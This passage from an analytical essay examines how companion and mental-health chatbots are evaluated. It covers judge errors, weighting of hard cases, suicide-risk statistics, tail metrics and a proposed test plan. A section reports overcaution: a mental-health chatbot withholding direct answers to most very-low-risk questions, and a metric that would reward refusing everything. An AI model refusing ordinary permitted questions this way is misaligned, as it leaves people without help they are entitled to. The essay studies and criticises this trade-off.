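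The judge's mistakes alone could produce a drop even if it agrees with the experts on 87% of criteria overall. Suppose a model meets 60% of the criteria in both the normal and the hard cases. The judge's mistakes cancel out on the normal cases, but on the hard cases it overlooks a quarter of the criteria that the model met and makes no other mistakes. The measured rate then falls from 60% to 45%, although the replies are equally good. The judge would still agree with the experts on 85% of the criteria in the hard cases, and it would need to agree on about 88% in the normal cases to reach 87% overall.

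There is no evidence that Claude's mistakes were so one-sided. If they were equally common in both directions and in both sets, they would make a real drop look about a quarter smaller. To settle the question, the team would have to report agreement on the hard cases and count how often the judge was too strict and how often too generous. It may already have the data, since a sample with the usual share of hard cases would include about 25 of them, with some 240 criteria.

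### When the judge falls off the cliff

Judges can also have cliff-like drops. While developing Echo-N1's second reward, for sounding human, Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested how well language models distinguish human from machine writing. They used a standard set and a set of hard negatives, which are examples chosen to mislead the judge.

| Judge | Standard set | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1% | 12.5% |
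| GPT-5 | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.7% | 32.3% |
| Echo-N1 team's judge, with context | 89.5% | 31.3% |
| Echo-N1 team's judge, without context | 90.8% | 90.6% |

The team collected the hard negatives from an earlier training attempt, in which a model learned to write strange replies that an LLM judge accepted as human. Like HeartBench's hard set, these examples were chosen because models had failed on them, which partly explains the low scores. But the team says people find them trivial, and all three leading models scored below chance on them.

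The team's own judge with context, which reads the conversation before the reply, was right nine times out of ten on the standard set but less than a third of the time on the hard negatives. The accuracy of the judge without context barely dropped, but the team rejected it because, when it supplied the reward, the model learned to write natural-sounding replies that made little sense in the conversation. A judge can evidently do well on one collection of hard cases and still miss a failure that the collection doesn't contain.

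Gemini was much better at recognising empathy than at recognising human writing. In the team's empathy test, a judge had to pick the better of two replies and make the same choice when their order was swapped. Gemini did this 88.8% of the time on material like the training data. But it needed instructions thousands of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and its performance collapsed abruptly when the team shortened them.

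Zhang, Sun and colleagues conclude from these tests that general-purpose models are not reliable judges of human-like or empathetic conversation, even with strong prompting. Yet they use Gemini to judge the live test. Their best defence is that they ask Gemini narrower questions in the live test and describe each possible answer. That probably helps, but they don't compare Gemini's live scores with human ones.

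Judges are likely to have trouble with many of the same conversations as the models they grade. If a user jokes about being "promoted to unpaid therapist" for their family, a judge that takes this literally might approve of the model's congratulations, hiding a failure. It might also mark down a model that responded to the user's exhaustion, creating a false drop. HeartBench's criteria reduce this risk because someone has worked out in advance what a good reply should do. If a criterion is whether the reply recognises the exhaustion behind the joke, the judge doesn't have to detect the joke unaided.

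The benchmark AttuneBench also avoids the problem, by having participants rate their own conversations. A low score therefore can't be caused by a simulated user or a model judge. Participants know whether they felt understood, whereas the annotators in EMPA's pilot had to imagine being someone else and often disagreed.

Testing with real people doesn't remove chance, and it makes repetition harder. A simulated user can start the same conversation five times with no memory of the earlier ones, but a person who has already talked through a divorce with one model is changed by that conversation before starting the next. Participants can also enjoy a reply that does them little good, such as warm agreement with an unfair judgement of themselves. Testers could use real people to check whether simulated users and judges go wrong in the hardest cases, and use simulations for the repeated runs that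 people can't provide.

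## Whether the worst cases should count for more than the best

Zhang, Sun and colleagues found that Echo-N1's greatest weakness was its worst-case performance, but this doesn't show that a model's worst cases matter more than its best. Even with a perfect measurement of every model's worst-case performance, a developer deciding how much routine quality to give up to improve it would still need to know how common the hard cases are and how much harm a failure in them does.

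### A break-even calculation

Suppose a developer has to choose between two hypothetical models. Model A scores 90 on routine cases and 30 on hard ones, while model B scores 82 and 70. If 2% of conversations are hard, A averages 88.8 and B averages 81.8, so A leads by 7 points.

This average treats a point in a hard case as worth the same as a point in a routine one. Suppose it is worth w times as much. A's better routine replies then give it an advantage of 0.98 × 8 = 7.84, and B's better hard ones give it an advantage of 0.02 × 40 × w = 0.8w. B wins once w is greater than 9.8. In general, the break-even weight is

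w = (1 − p)/p × (routine gap / hard gap)

where p is the share of conversations that are hard.

There are 49 routine conversations here for every hard one. Choosing B therefore gives 49 people a reply that is 8 points worse so that one person gets a reply that is 40 points better. Most people would probably accept that trade if the 49 get a slightly blander chat about work and the one person is thinking of suicide. They might not if that person is a prickly user who wanted a cleverer answer.

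The result depends heavily on the share of hard cases. Apart from the 2%, the shares in this table come from real products and tests discussed below.

| Share of hard cases | A's average | B's average | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 89.9 | 82.0 | 133 |
| 2% | 88.8 | 81.8 | 9.8 |
| 4% | 87.6 | 81.5 | 4.8 |
| 28.3% | 73.0 | 78.6 | 0.5 |

If more than one case in six is hard, B is the better choice even when hard cases get no extra weight. Judging models only by their worst performance is difficult to defend, because it would favor B even if only one conversation in a billion were hard. The reasonable version of the claim is that hard cases deserve extra weight, and the dispute is about how much.

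### How many users are in danger

The argument for giving the worst cases more weight usually starts with scale. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT now has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). If the shares haven't changed, about 1.8 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 840,000 show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

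These figures are rough. The shares are more than a year older than the user count, and OpenAI warns that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers a lot. A weekly share is also a poor guide to the yearly one. If the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly share would still be 0.15%, but if they were a random set of users each week, it would be about 7.5%.

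However, having more users isn't in itself a reason to prioritise the worst cases. More users means more people in crisis, but also more people who get a slightly worse routine reply, so the number of users doesn't appear in the break-even formula.

The formula includes the share of hard cases, which is small for ChatGPT. If 0.15% of conversations were hard, a point in a hard case would have to be worth 133 routine points for B to be the better choice. OpenAI found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts in only 0.05% of messages, and at that share a hard-case point would have to be worth about 400 routine points. So the case for the floor holds only if the harm in these conversations is very large.

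### What a failure costs

A weight of 133 may well be justified, because a routine reply that is 8 points better makes a conversation a little more pleasant, whereas a bad reply to somebody in a crisis can contribute to a death. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that linked at least seven suicides to long ChatGPT conversations. The article notes that such links don't establish that the chatbot caused the deaths, but if it contributed to even a few of them, the weight doesn't seem excessive.

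The risk also seems to be greater in conversations where users depend on the model most. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules.

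OpenAI has since reported that its newer models follow safety policy in about 99% of their responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends. This is a large improvement, but the percentages are of responses rather than conversations. If each response had an independent 1% chance of breaking the policy, a conversation with 50 responses would have a 39% chance of at least one lapse. Real lapses probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower the share of conversations with a lapse. The simulated conversations are also much riskier than typical chats.

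People in distress may also use chatbots for support more than others do. Stamatis and colleagues cite research in which nearly half of people with mental health conditions reported using language models for psychological support. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) cites a survey in which three in ten American adults used digital tools of any kind for their mental health. The surveys asked different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

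Hard cases also reach chatbots because some people keep their distress from others, as NPR's main story shows. Sophie Rottenberg, 29, died by suicide in February 2025. She had confided in ChatGPT for months while hiding how bad things were from her parents, her best friend and her therapist. A psychologist at the American Psychological Association told NPR that many people don't turn to each other because they feel they are a burden. These users may confide only in the chatbot, so nobody else would notice a bad reply.

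The share of hard cases therefore depends on the product. Stamatis and colleagues examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. A language model flagged some of the sessions as possibly involving suicide or self-harm. In three of these, the chatbot gave no crisis response to a mention of self-harm. Those three were 0.38% of the flagged sessions, which implies that about 790 were flagged, or 4% of the sample. Some of the flags were probably false alarms, but if all of them count as hard cases, the break-even weight falls to 4.8.

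The last step in the argument is that a model repeats its mistakes. In a clinic with fifty counsellors, each has different weaknesses, so a client who gets nowhere with one can try another. But if a chatbot mishandles a certain kind of user, it mishandles every user of that kind, and does so again when they come back.

But repetition doesn't increase the expected number of failures, and it means one correction can help everybody. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update cut the replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80% across several kinds of sensitive conversation. Because models repeat their mistakes, there is good reason to look hard for those mistakes, but less reason to give them extra weight in a score.

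### Hard cases in tests and in life

The argument from suicide concerns people in danger, but the difficulty labels in the Echo-N1 test don't measure danger. A user in a hard or extreme case may be grieving or suicidal, but may also be a guarded person with a career problem who rejects every attempt at kindness. Failing that person is a fault, but it is hard to see why a point there should count as much as 133 points elsewhere. The argument therefore doesn't carry over to the Echo-N1 scores unless somebody shows which failures would put a person at risk.

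Hard cases are also much more common in tests than in life, so the choice of test cases affects how much they count. Hard and extreme cases make up 53.3% of the Echo-N1 test. If their real share were 2%, a plain average over that test would give each of them about 56 times the weight of a routine case, relative to how often each occurs in life. Model B would beat model A by 75.6 to 58.0, although nobody had decided to give the worst cases extra weight.

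According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI also built its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around difficult cases, where existing models weren't yet giving ideal replies. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated GPT-5 met the company's standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. On difficult conversations about other mental health problems, the rate rose from 27% to 92%.

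These tests are useful for finding faults, but they don't show how often faults occur. OpenAI says that the error rates don't represent average traffic, so applying the remaining 9% to 1.8 million people would not show that ChatGPT fails 162,000 of them every week.

In published tests on suicide and self-harm, Ash's failure rates ranged from 0.4% to 11.27%, while in real use it failed in 0.38% of flagged sessions. Part of this gap exists because the tests left out a separate classifier that the real app uses to detect suicide risk. The 0.38% figure may also be too low, because clinicians reviewed only conversations that the language model had flagged.

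In August 2026, the nonprofit AI lab Transluce published an evaluation of 77 model variants in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis. It used anonymised information about real ChatGPT and Claude conversations to make its 157 simulated users more realistic, though it designed many of them as difficult edge cases. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Performance in these difficult cases has therefore improved a good deal in two years, but it still varies widely between current models.

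A test can also focus too much on emergencies. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) argues that most evaluations do this and leave a gap in what we know about the full range of mental health conversations. Its new benchmark has 1,215 synthetic conversations. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports that 53.5% of them are not acute and 28.3% are emergencies, and that the mix of topics doesn't match real use of ChatGPT. If 28.3% of the cases were hard, B would still beat A on a plain average.

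HealthBench has the opposite problem. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), an article in *BMJ Mental Health*, identified 332 mental health conversations among the benchmark's 5,000, of which 4.5% (about 15) concerned a suicidal crisis and 0.9% (about 3) psychosis. A model could go from perfect scores to zero on all the suicidal crisis conversations and lose only 0.3 points from its average. The article recommends reporting results separately for each kind of case, which would at least let readers choose their own weights.

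### What caution costs

In the invented example, B has a higher floor but scores 8 points lower in routine conversation. Raising the floor in real models may also make them so cautious that they stop answering ordinary questions.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from Stamatis and colleagues, who asked Ash and three GPT-5 models 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. They used a language model to classify whether each reply answered the question directly. Clinicians had already rated how risky a direct answer would be.

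| Risk of the question | Ash | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 5.25% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium | 18.3% | 61.9% | 68.7% | 66.1% |
| High | 0% | 33.6% | 78.8% | 56.2% |
| Very high | 0.17% | 0% | 13.67% | 0.17% |

Ash was clearly safer on the high-risk questions, but it gave no direct answer to about 95% of the very-low-risk ones, which the GPT-5 models always answered. If very-low-risk questions were 49 times as common as high-risk ones, Ash would leave 60 to 140 of them without a direct answer for every high-risk answer it avoided, depending on the GPT-5 model used for comparison. An indirect reply can still be kind and useful, so these numbers don't measure how many people were harmed. But they do show that caution can have a large downside when harmless questions are much more common.

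The paper's headline comparison doesn't show this drawback. Its abstract gives rates of "enabling or harmful content" of up to 11.27% for Ash and 54.4% for general models. These are the shares of all 30 questions, including the harmless ones, that Ash and GPT-5 answered directly, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect score. Several of the researchers, including Stamatis, work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, so independent testers should repeat the comparison.

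Refusing to engage and suggesting professional help also has a downside for the user. Stamatis and colleagues cite estimates that only 6.9% of people with mental health disorders worldwide receive effective treatment and median waits for psychiatric services in the United States are 43 to 67 days.

However, the same results show that caution and usefulness aren't always opposed. GPT-5 answered every very-low-risk question directly and none of the very-high-risk ones. The difficulty is with questions of intermediate risk, where a direct answer could help one person and endanger another. Transluce found a similar problem in creative writing, where recent models remained willing to help with stories about suicide even when the details suggested that the user might be the subject. But a model that refused all stories about suicide would fail novelists and people who write to cope with a loss.

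OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. If independent tests confirm this, developers can improve a model's worst responses without making it overcautious, at least for now. But the claim is about refusals, so routine conversations may still have become blander.

Another way to avoid the trade-off is to use two models. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had begun to send sensitive conversations to safer models. Suppose a system uses model A for most conversations, and a detector sends the ones that look hard to model B. The detector catches 80% of the hard cases and wrongly diverts 5% of the routine ones. The system then scores 89.6 on routine cases and 62 on hard ones, for a plain average of 89.0, which is higher than either model's alone. It remains better than using B for everyone until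 a point on a hard case counts as much as about 47 points on routine cases.

About three-quarters of the diverted conversations would be routine, but diverting them does little harm because B handles them nearly as well as A. The bigger danger is that the detector would miss users who hide their distress, and these may be the users A handles worst.

### Weights for different uses

Zhang, Sun and colleagues recommend choosing the weights to suit the use. They would give stability an extremely high weight in crisis work and efficiency a high weight in practical counselling. For long-term companionship, they would put more weight on outcomes and tolerate a less direct route. In their own combined score, they kept efficiency at 20%, half the weight of outcome or stability, because rewarding speed might encourage impatient, preachy replies.

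Changing the weights can change which model wins. With weights of 20% for outcome, 20% for stability and 60% for efficiency, Qwen3-235B would beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 85.6 to 80.2. If outcome stayed at 20% but stability rose to 70% and efficiency fell to 10%, Gemini would win by 90.2 to 85.5. These weights are illustrations, because the team gives no numbers for the different uses.

None of these weights directly emphasizes a model's worst cases, though. Even the stability index is an average over all 30 cases. If a model's stability score fell from 80 to 0 in one case, its stability index would fall by 2.7 points and its combined score by only 1.1. A developer who wanted to protect users in crisis would have to give the worst cases extra weight, for example with one of the tail measures in the next section.

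MentalHealthBench weights behaviour instead of difficulty. Specialists gave each criterion a value between −10 and 10 according to its clinical importance, as Diario TI reports, so a dangerous mistake can lower the score more than a clumsy phrase. This fits the argument for emphasising a model's worst replies better than weighting by difficulty does, because a reply can do serious harm in a conversation that looked easy.

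Weighting hard cases heavily also magnifies errors in scoring them. At the break-even weight of 9.8, a 5-point error in a model's hard-case score matters as much as a 1-point error in its routine score. On the plain average, the hard-case error would have to be 49 points to have the same effect. Hard cases are difficult to score, and the clinicians who rated sensitive replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

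The claim that a model's worst performance matters more than its best is therefore strongest when many vulnerable people use the product, failures are dangerous, and no detector can reliably pass the hard cases to a better model. The claim fails when the hard cases are rare and merely awkward, or when a model improves its worst performance by withholding ordinary help. For example, there is little reason to make a hobby chatbot worse for everyone else because it sometimes bores a difficult user.

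Echo-N1 ranks behind the three leading models however the cases are weighted, because each of those models passed more of the easy and medium cases and more of the hard and extreme ones. A developer choosing among these four models on success rates wouldn't have to accept worse results on the easier cases to get better results on the harder ones.

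## How to measure stability and generalisation in the hardest cases

A developer who wants to give more weight to a model's worst cases first needs to measure how bad those cases are. Several metrics do this, and they can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Some measure how scores vary from case to case, while others measure how scores vary between runs of the same case.

### Measures across cases

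Suppose a benchmark has N cases and mᵢ is the model's average score in case i over all its runs. The standard deviation across cases is

SD = √( Σ (mᵢ − m)² / N )

where m is the average over all the cases. It shows how uneven a model is, but not in which direction. The invented cliff model, with eight scores of 90 and two of 2, has a standard deviation of 35.2. So does a model with eight scores of 2 and two of 90, which would be useless to most people.

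A low quantile describes only the low end of the scores. The 20% quantile is the lowest score x for which at least 20% of cases score x or less. It marks where the worst scores begin but doesn't measure how far they fall below that point. If the two lowest of ten scores are 60 and 55, the quantile is 60, and it is still 60 if they are 60 and 0.

The mean of the worst share of cases does include the depth. Its name in finance is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. If m₍₁₎ is the lowest case score, m₍₂₎ the next lowest and so on, and the tail contains k cases, then

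CVaR = (m₍₁₎ + m₍₂₎ + … + m₍ₖ₎) / k

This calculation gave the level model 70, the slope model 52.5 and the cliff model 2 for their worst fifth. *SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harms from language models, uses the average over the worst 5% of prompts as its main safety measure because it reflects how severe the tail is. Some papers measure losses instead of scores and label the tail from the other end. In *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026), CVaR at level 0.9 is the average loss on the hardest 10% of tasks, so lower is better.

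Papers often define CVaR as the average of all scores at or below the quantile, which goes wrong with pass/fail results. If a model passes seven cases out of ten, its worst half consists of three failures and two passes, an average of 40%. But the median result is a pass, so averaging all scores at or below the median includes all ten cases and gives 70%. Sorting the cases and averaging the worst five avoids the problem. CVaR is also unstable in small tests. The worst 10% of 30 cases is three cases, so a single conversation can change it by 33 percentage points.

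The gap between difficulty levels is simpler:

gap = average on the easiest level − average on the hardest level

In the recount of Echo-N1's table, this measure was 55 points (75% − 20%). Unlike the other measures, it connects low scores to difficulty, but it depends on accurate difficulty labels and can't distinguish a steady decline from a sudden one.

Worst-case scores can give a very different picture from average scores. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, had eight models extract records from a deliberately unreliable data service. GPT-4o ranked fifth by average score, but its worst score was 0. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, never scored below 0.787 out of 1.

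### Measures across runs

HealthBench uses worst-at-k, which is the expected lowest score in k runs of a case, averaged over the cases. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) describes a version with 60 cases, each run ten times. For each case, the testers draw k of the ten scores at random and keep the lowest, then plot how the average falls as k grows.

It is more precise to average over every possible draw. If s₍₁₎ is the lowest of a case's n scores, s₍₂₎ the next lowest and so on, then for that case

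worst-at-k = Σ s₍ᵢ₎ × C(n − i, k − 1) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Take the five imaginary attempts at the ninth case that scored 2, 88, 91, 85 and 90. Their mean is 71.2, their worst-at-2 is 52.9 and their worst-at-5 is 2. For the attempts that scored 2, 5, 0, 3 and 4, the mean is 2.8 and worst-at-2 is 1.6. A large difference between the mean and worst-at-k therefore points to bad runs, and a small one to steady performance, good or bad. But worst-at-k is still an average over cases, so one terrible case among a hundred hardly changes it.

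*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for tests in which each run passes or fails. It is the chance that all k runs of a case succeed, averaged over the cases. The benchmark tests a model as a customer service agent for a shop and an airline, with a language model playing the customer. A run succeeds if the database ends in the right state and the customer has received the required information, so the test needs no judge.

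If c of a case's n runs succeed, the unbiased estimate for that case is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

"Unbiased" means the estimate is right on average over many repetitions of the test. With four successes in five runs, for example, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. The shortcut (c/n)^k gives estimates that are too high on average. For a model with a 70% chance of success, the true pass^5 is 17%, but the shortcut applied to five runs gives 31% on average.

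Programmers more often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. That makes sense for code, because somebody can test ten programs and keep only one, but nobody can undo a conversation with a grieving person.

Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single runs in the shop, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. They reasonably took this as a sign of fragile, inconsistent behaviour. But if the model had a 61% chance of success in every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. It must have been quite reliable in some tasks and much worse in others, so its failures came from both bad luck and persistent weakness. Pass^k alone doesn't show which caused more of them.

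### Two models with the same average

Suppose model A succeeds 70% of the time in every case, while model B always succeeds in 70% of the cases and always fails in the rest. (These are different models from A and B in the break-even calculation.) If each case is run enough times to measure its success rate accurately, the results are as follows.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 70% | 70% |
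| Standard deviation across cases | 0 points | 46 points |
| 10% quantile | 70% | 0% |
| Mean of the worst 30% of cases | 70% | 0% |
| pass^5 | 17% | 70% |
| pass@5 | 99.8% | 70% |

Pass^5 strongly favours B, the model with the cliff, but the mean of the worst 30% favours A just as strongly. Worst-at-5 gives the same result as pass^5 because, on a pass/fail scale, the lowest of five results is a pass only if all five are passes.

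*Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) makes the same point about multiple-choice tests, where a score of 0.5 can come from a model that always gets the same half of the questions right or from one that has an even chance of getting each question right.

Variation between runs and variation between cases need separate measures. A developer who selected companions by pass^5 alone would choose B, and three users in ten would never get help from it. With A, every user would sometimes have a bad conversation. *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of the customer service tests in Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency by dividing pass^3 by the average success rate. This ratio also favours B, which scores a perfect 1, while A scores 0.49.

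The intraclass correlation shows how the variation divides between cases and runs. Using B and W for the variance between cases and between runs, as before, it is

ρ = B / (B + W)

ρ is 0 for model A and 1 for model B. With pass/fail results from n runs of each case, W is the average over cases of p(1 − p) × n/(n − 1), where p is the share of a case's runs that succeeded. B is the variance of p across cases minus W/n. In the programming study by Zhou, Wen and colleagues, ρ ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, so those models were closer to model B than to model A.

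Social tests show a hint of the same. *NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran five leading models three times on 137 questions about social situations. On communication questions, the models' weakest area, 78.3% of model-question pairs were right all three times or wrong all three times, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. But the models ran at temperature 0 and only ranked three prepared replies, so their answers would probably vary more in live conversations.

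As with Echo-N1's results, one run per case isn't enough to distinguish the two models. Five runs help, but Model A would still have been unlucky in some cases, so its worst 30% would average about 47% instead of 70%. Using some of the runs to pick out the worst cases and others to score them solves this problem. A's average then returns to 70%, while B's stays at 0.

### Fixing difficulty before the test

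The deficit score from Echo-N1 is a reasonable start for labelling difficulty, because it doesn't depend on the tested models' results. A stronger method would be to have several people rate each case without seeing any model's results, and to publish the labels before testing begins.

Others could adapt the review procedure used for NICE. Two evaluators first looked for ambiguous wording and unclear answers, and then ten more independently rated each revised question from 1 to 5 on reliability, validity and neutrality. Qi and colleagues had decided in advance to keep only questions that scored at least 3.5 on all three. None of the twelve evaluators had written questions or knew how the models had done.

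In NICE, a question that evaluators marked down was revised and returned to the same evaluators until it passed. People may be inclined to approve changes they asked for, so new evaluators would be a better check. NICE also doesn't use the ratings to sort questions by difficulty, so testers would have to add that step.

Item response theory, a method from exam design, estimates difficulty from results instead. In a common version, the chance that a model passes a case is

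P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the case's difficulty and a is how sharply the case separates strong models from weak ones. When θ equals b, the chance is 50%. The testers fit all these numbers at once to a table of many models' results on many cases.

A "valley" is then a case that a model fails far more often than its ability and the case's difficulty predict. For example, if a = 1, the model's ability is 2 and the case's difficulty is 0, the model should pass 88% of the time. If it fails all five of five runs, which would happen by chance in about one in 40,000 sets of five, something about that case makes this model in particular fail. Testers should still allow for the number of cases they searched.

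The method needs results from many models, and six, as in the Echo-N1 test, are too few. The model being tested shouldn't be among those used to set the difficulties. The method also assumes a single scale of ability, which conflicts with the second view. If many cases fit the curve badly, and models that fail one of them also tend to fail the others, that would be evidence of a separate ability.

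### New kinds of user and small changes

To test generalisation, developers have to hold back whole families of cases from training and tuning, such as all users who reject comfort or all crises about values and beliefs. They then measure the difference between the model's average scores on familiar and unfamiliar families at the same difficulty level. Holding back random cases is a much weaker test, because a near-copy of each may remain in the training data.

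Test cases soon become familiar once they are published. EMPA's persona cards are on a public website, so developers can train models on them, deliberately or not. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues describe how to add new cases to the test from written instructions, which would help if the new cases stayed private. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues generate their data from a random seed, which makes it harder for a model to memorise the answers, but they warn that a model can still learn the generator's patterns.

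It is also possible to keep the situation and change the person. Mou, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentSense*, took 245 scenario templates from film and television scripts and filled each with five different sets of characters. Their profile sensitivity index is

PSI = average over templates of the standard deviation across the five versions

A low value means the model does about equally well whoever is involved. GPT-4o had the lowest value for reaching social goals, at 6.99 points, while the three Llama 2 models were near 22. These models are old, but the index is still useful.

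It also has two faults that testers could correct. First, the models ran at a temperature of 1, so part of the variation between versions is ordinary variation between runs of the same version. Testers could run one unchanged version five times to measure how much to subtract. Second, GPT-4o's average was 88 out of 100, which leaves less room for variation than the Llama 2 averages of 31 to 56.

Mou and colleagues found that 7.4% of templates gave significantly different results when the characters changed. At the 5% significance level they used, chance alone would produce about 5%, so most of these templates may not be sensitive to the characters at all. Their review of these templates is more informative, because it found that some involved emotional problems among several characters, and these problems depended on personal details that the substitute characters lacked. Hard companionship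 cases involve similar material.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, also proposes correlating a model's scores on a set of abilities before a change in the test conditions with its scores afterwards. The correlation shows whether the model keeps the same strengths and weaknesses. But a model that lost 40 points on every ability would have a perfect correlation, so evaluators also need to report the average score.

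### Testing for a break

With difficulty d fixed in advance, testers can compare two descriptions of a model's results. One is a straight decline:

score = u − v × d

The other adds a sudden loss of w points once difficulty passes some level t:

score = u − v × d − w (only when d > t)

The extra term should be judged by whether it predicts new cases better. For the invented slope model, the term adds nothing because a straight line already passes through all ten scores. For the cliff model, the best straight line predicts 111 for the easiest case, 51 for the eighth and 34 for the tenth, but the actual scores are 90, 90 and 2. Adding a break after the eighth case, with v = 0 and w = 88, fits the scores exactly.

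Because scores are noisy, testers who try every possible breakpoint t and keep the best one will find a "break" in almost any decline. They should choose t before the test. Otherwise, they can simulate a thousand sets of results from the straight line, search each set in the same way, and count how often a drop as large as the observed one appears. For pass/fail results, they should replace the straight line with an S-shaped curve like the one in item response theory, because a success rate can't fall below zero.

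Whether scores show a break also depends on how the difficulty levels are spaced. If two neighbouring levels are much further apart in difficulty than the others, a steady decline will look like a cliff between them, and no statistical test on one model can detect that. Comparing models helps, because if one drops sharply at a level where others of similar average skill decline gently, the scale alone can't be the cause.

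Detecting a sudden drop takes far more extreme cases than the five in the Echo-N1 test. Echo-N1 passed 20% of them, whereas a fairly regular decline would have given about 40%. If 20% is the true rate, testers would need about 40 extreme cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, even if they knew the expected rate was exactly 40%. If they had to measure both rates, they would need about 80 cases in each group.

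### How many cases are enough

If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a reasonable upper limit on the failure rate, which is close to 3/n.

| Cases without a failure | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A model that passes all 30 test cases could still fail almost one user in ten. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases with no failures, or about 470 with one failure.

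Extra runs don't substitute for new cases, because runs of the same case tend to succeed or fail together. Thirty cases with ten runs each make 300 conversations. If their intraclass correlation is 0.744, the median in the programming study, they provide about as much information as 39 independent conversations.

The limit also applies only to the kind of case in the test. Three hundred successes with users who accept comfort don't show how often a model fails with users who reject it. Scores on small subgroups can be especially misleading. NICE has 12 questions on communication, divided among six narrower skills, an average of two each. On multi-turn communication, one of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 answered every question correctly and Qwen3.6-Plus answered none correctly, but a gap based on so few questions is weak evidence of a difference in skill.

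For very rare failures, the 3/n bound requires a very large test. An alternative is to extrapolate from a smaller one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) reports attempts to predict the worst result in 10,000 to 90,000 queries from a test of 100 to 1,000. In the experiments on misuse, the better of two methods usually became more accurate with more test queries, but its typical error was still a factor of three or more. Such a forecast can't replace a larger test, but it may help in deciding whether to run one.

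Testers can also devote more of their runs to the steps where bad outcomes begin. Ordinary runs seldom reach the steps that produce the worst results, so *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) presents a way to choose which steps to sample more often. In a companionship test, this might mean restarting many runs from the moment a user takes offence. The testers would then have to weight those runs by how often users really take offence, or they would overestimate the failure rate.

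### A test plan

The following plan is for one companion model with live simulated users. The numbers follow from the calculations above but are a proposal, not an established standard.

| Part of the test | Cases | Runs | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main set, 80 cases at each of four difficulty levels | 320 | 3 of each | 960 |
| Worst 10% of the main set, tested again | 32 | 7 more of each | 224 |
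| Changed characters or settings | 40 | 3 of each of 4 new versions | 480 |
| Other models playing the user | 60 | 3 with each of 2 more models | 360 |
| Total | | | 2,024 |

The main set covers eight families of users, with ten cases per family at each of four difficulty levels. Independent raters assign the difficulty labels before testing. The testers keep two families secret from the developers, which gives 80 unfamiliar cases to compare with 240 familiar ones. If no case in the main set ends in a dangerous reply, the rate of dangerous replies for this mix of cases is probably below 1%. For the 80 extreme cases alone, the same result would mean the rate is probably below 3.7%.

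**Runs.** Zhou, Wen and colleagues give a formula for the most economical number of runs per case:

R = √( (W / B) × (cost of a new case / cost of a run) )

If W is 400 and B is 225, as in the earlier invented example, and writing a case costs as much as running four conversations, then R is 2.7, so three runs per case is about right. Three runs are also enough to estimate pass^3 and the intraclass correlation. The mean of the worst 10% uses new scores from the seven extra runs of the worst 32 cases, so cases that scored low by chance the first time don't lower it.

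One model simulates the user in the main set, and two others do so in a repeat of 60 of the cases, 15 from each level. If the drop at the hardest level appears with only one of the three models, the simulated user is the likely cause.

Three judge models from different companies score every conversation with the same rubric. None of them comes from the tested model's developer or steers the conversation. Five trained people also rate 100 of the conversations, at least half of them from the two harder levels.

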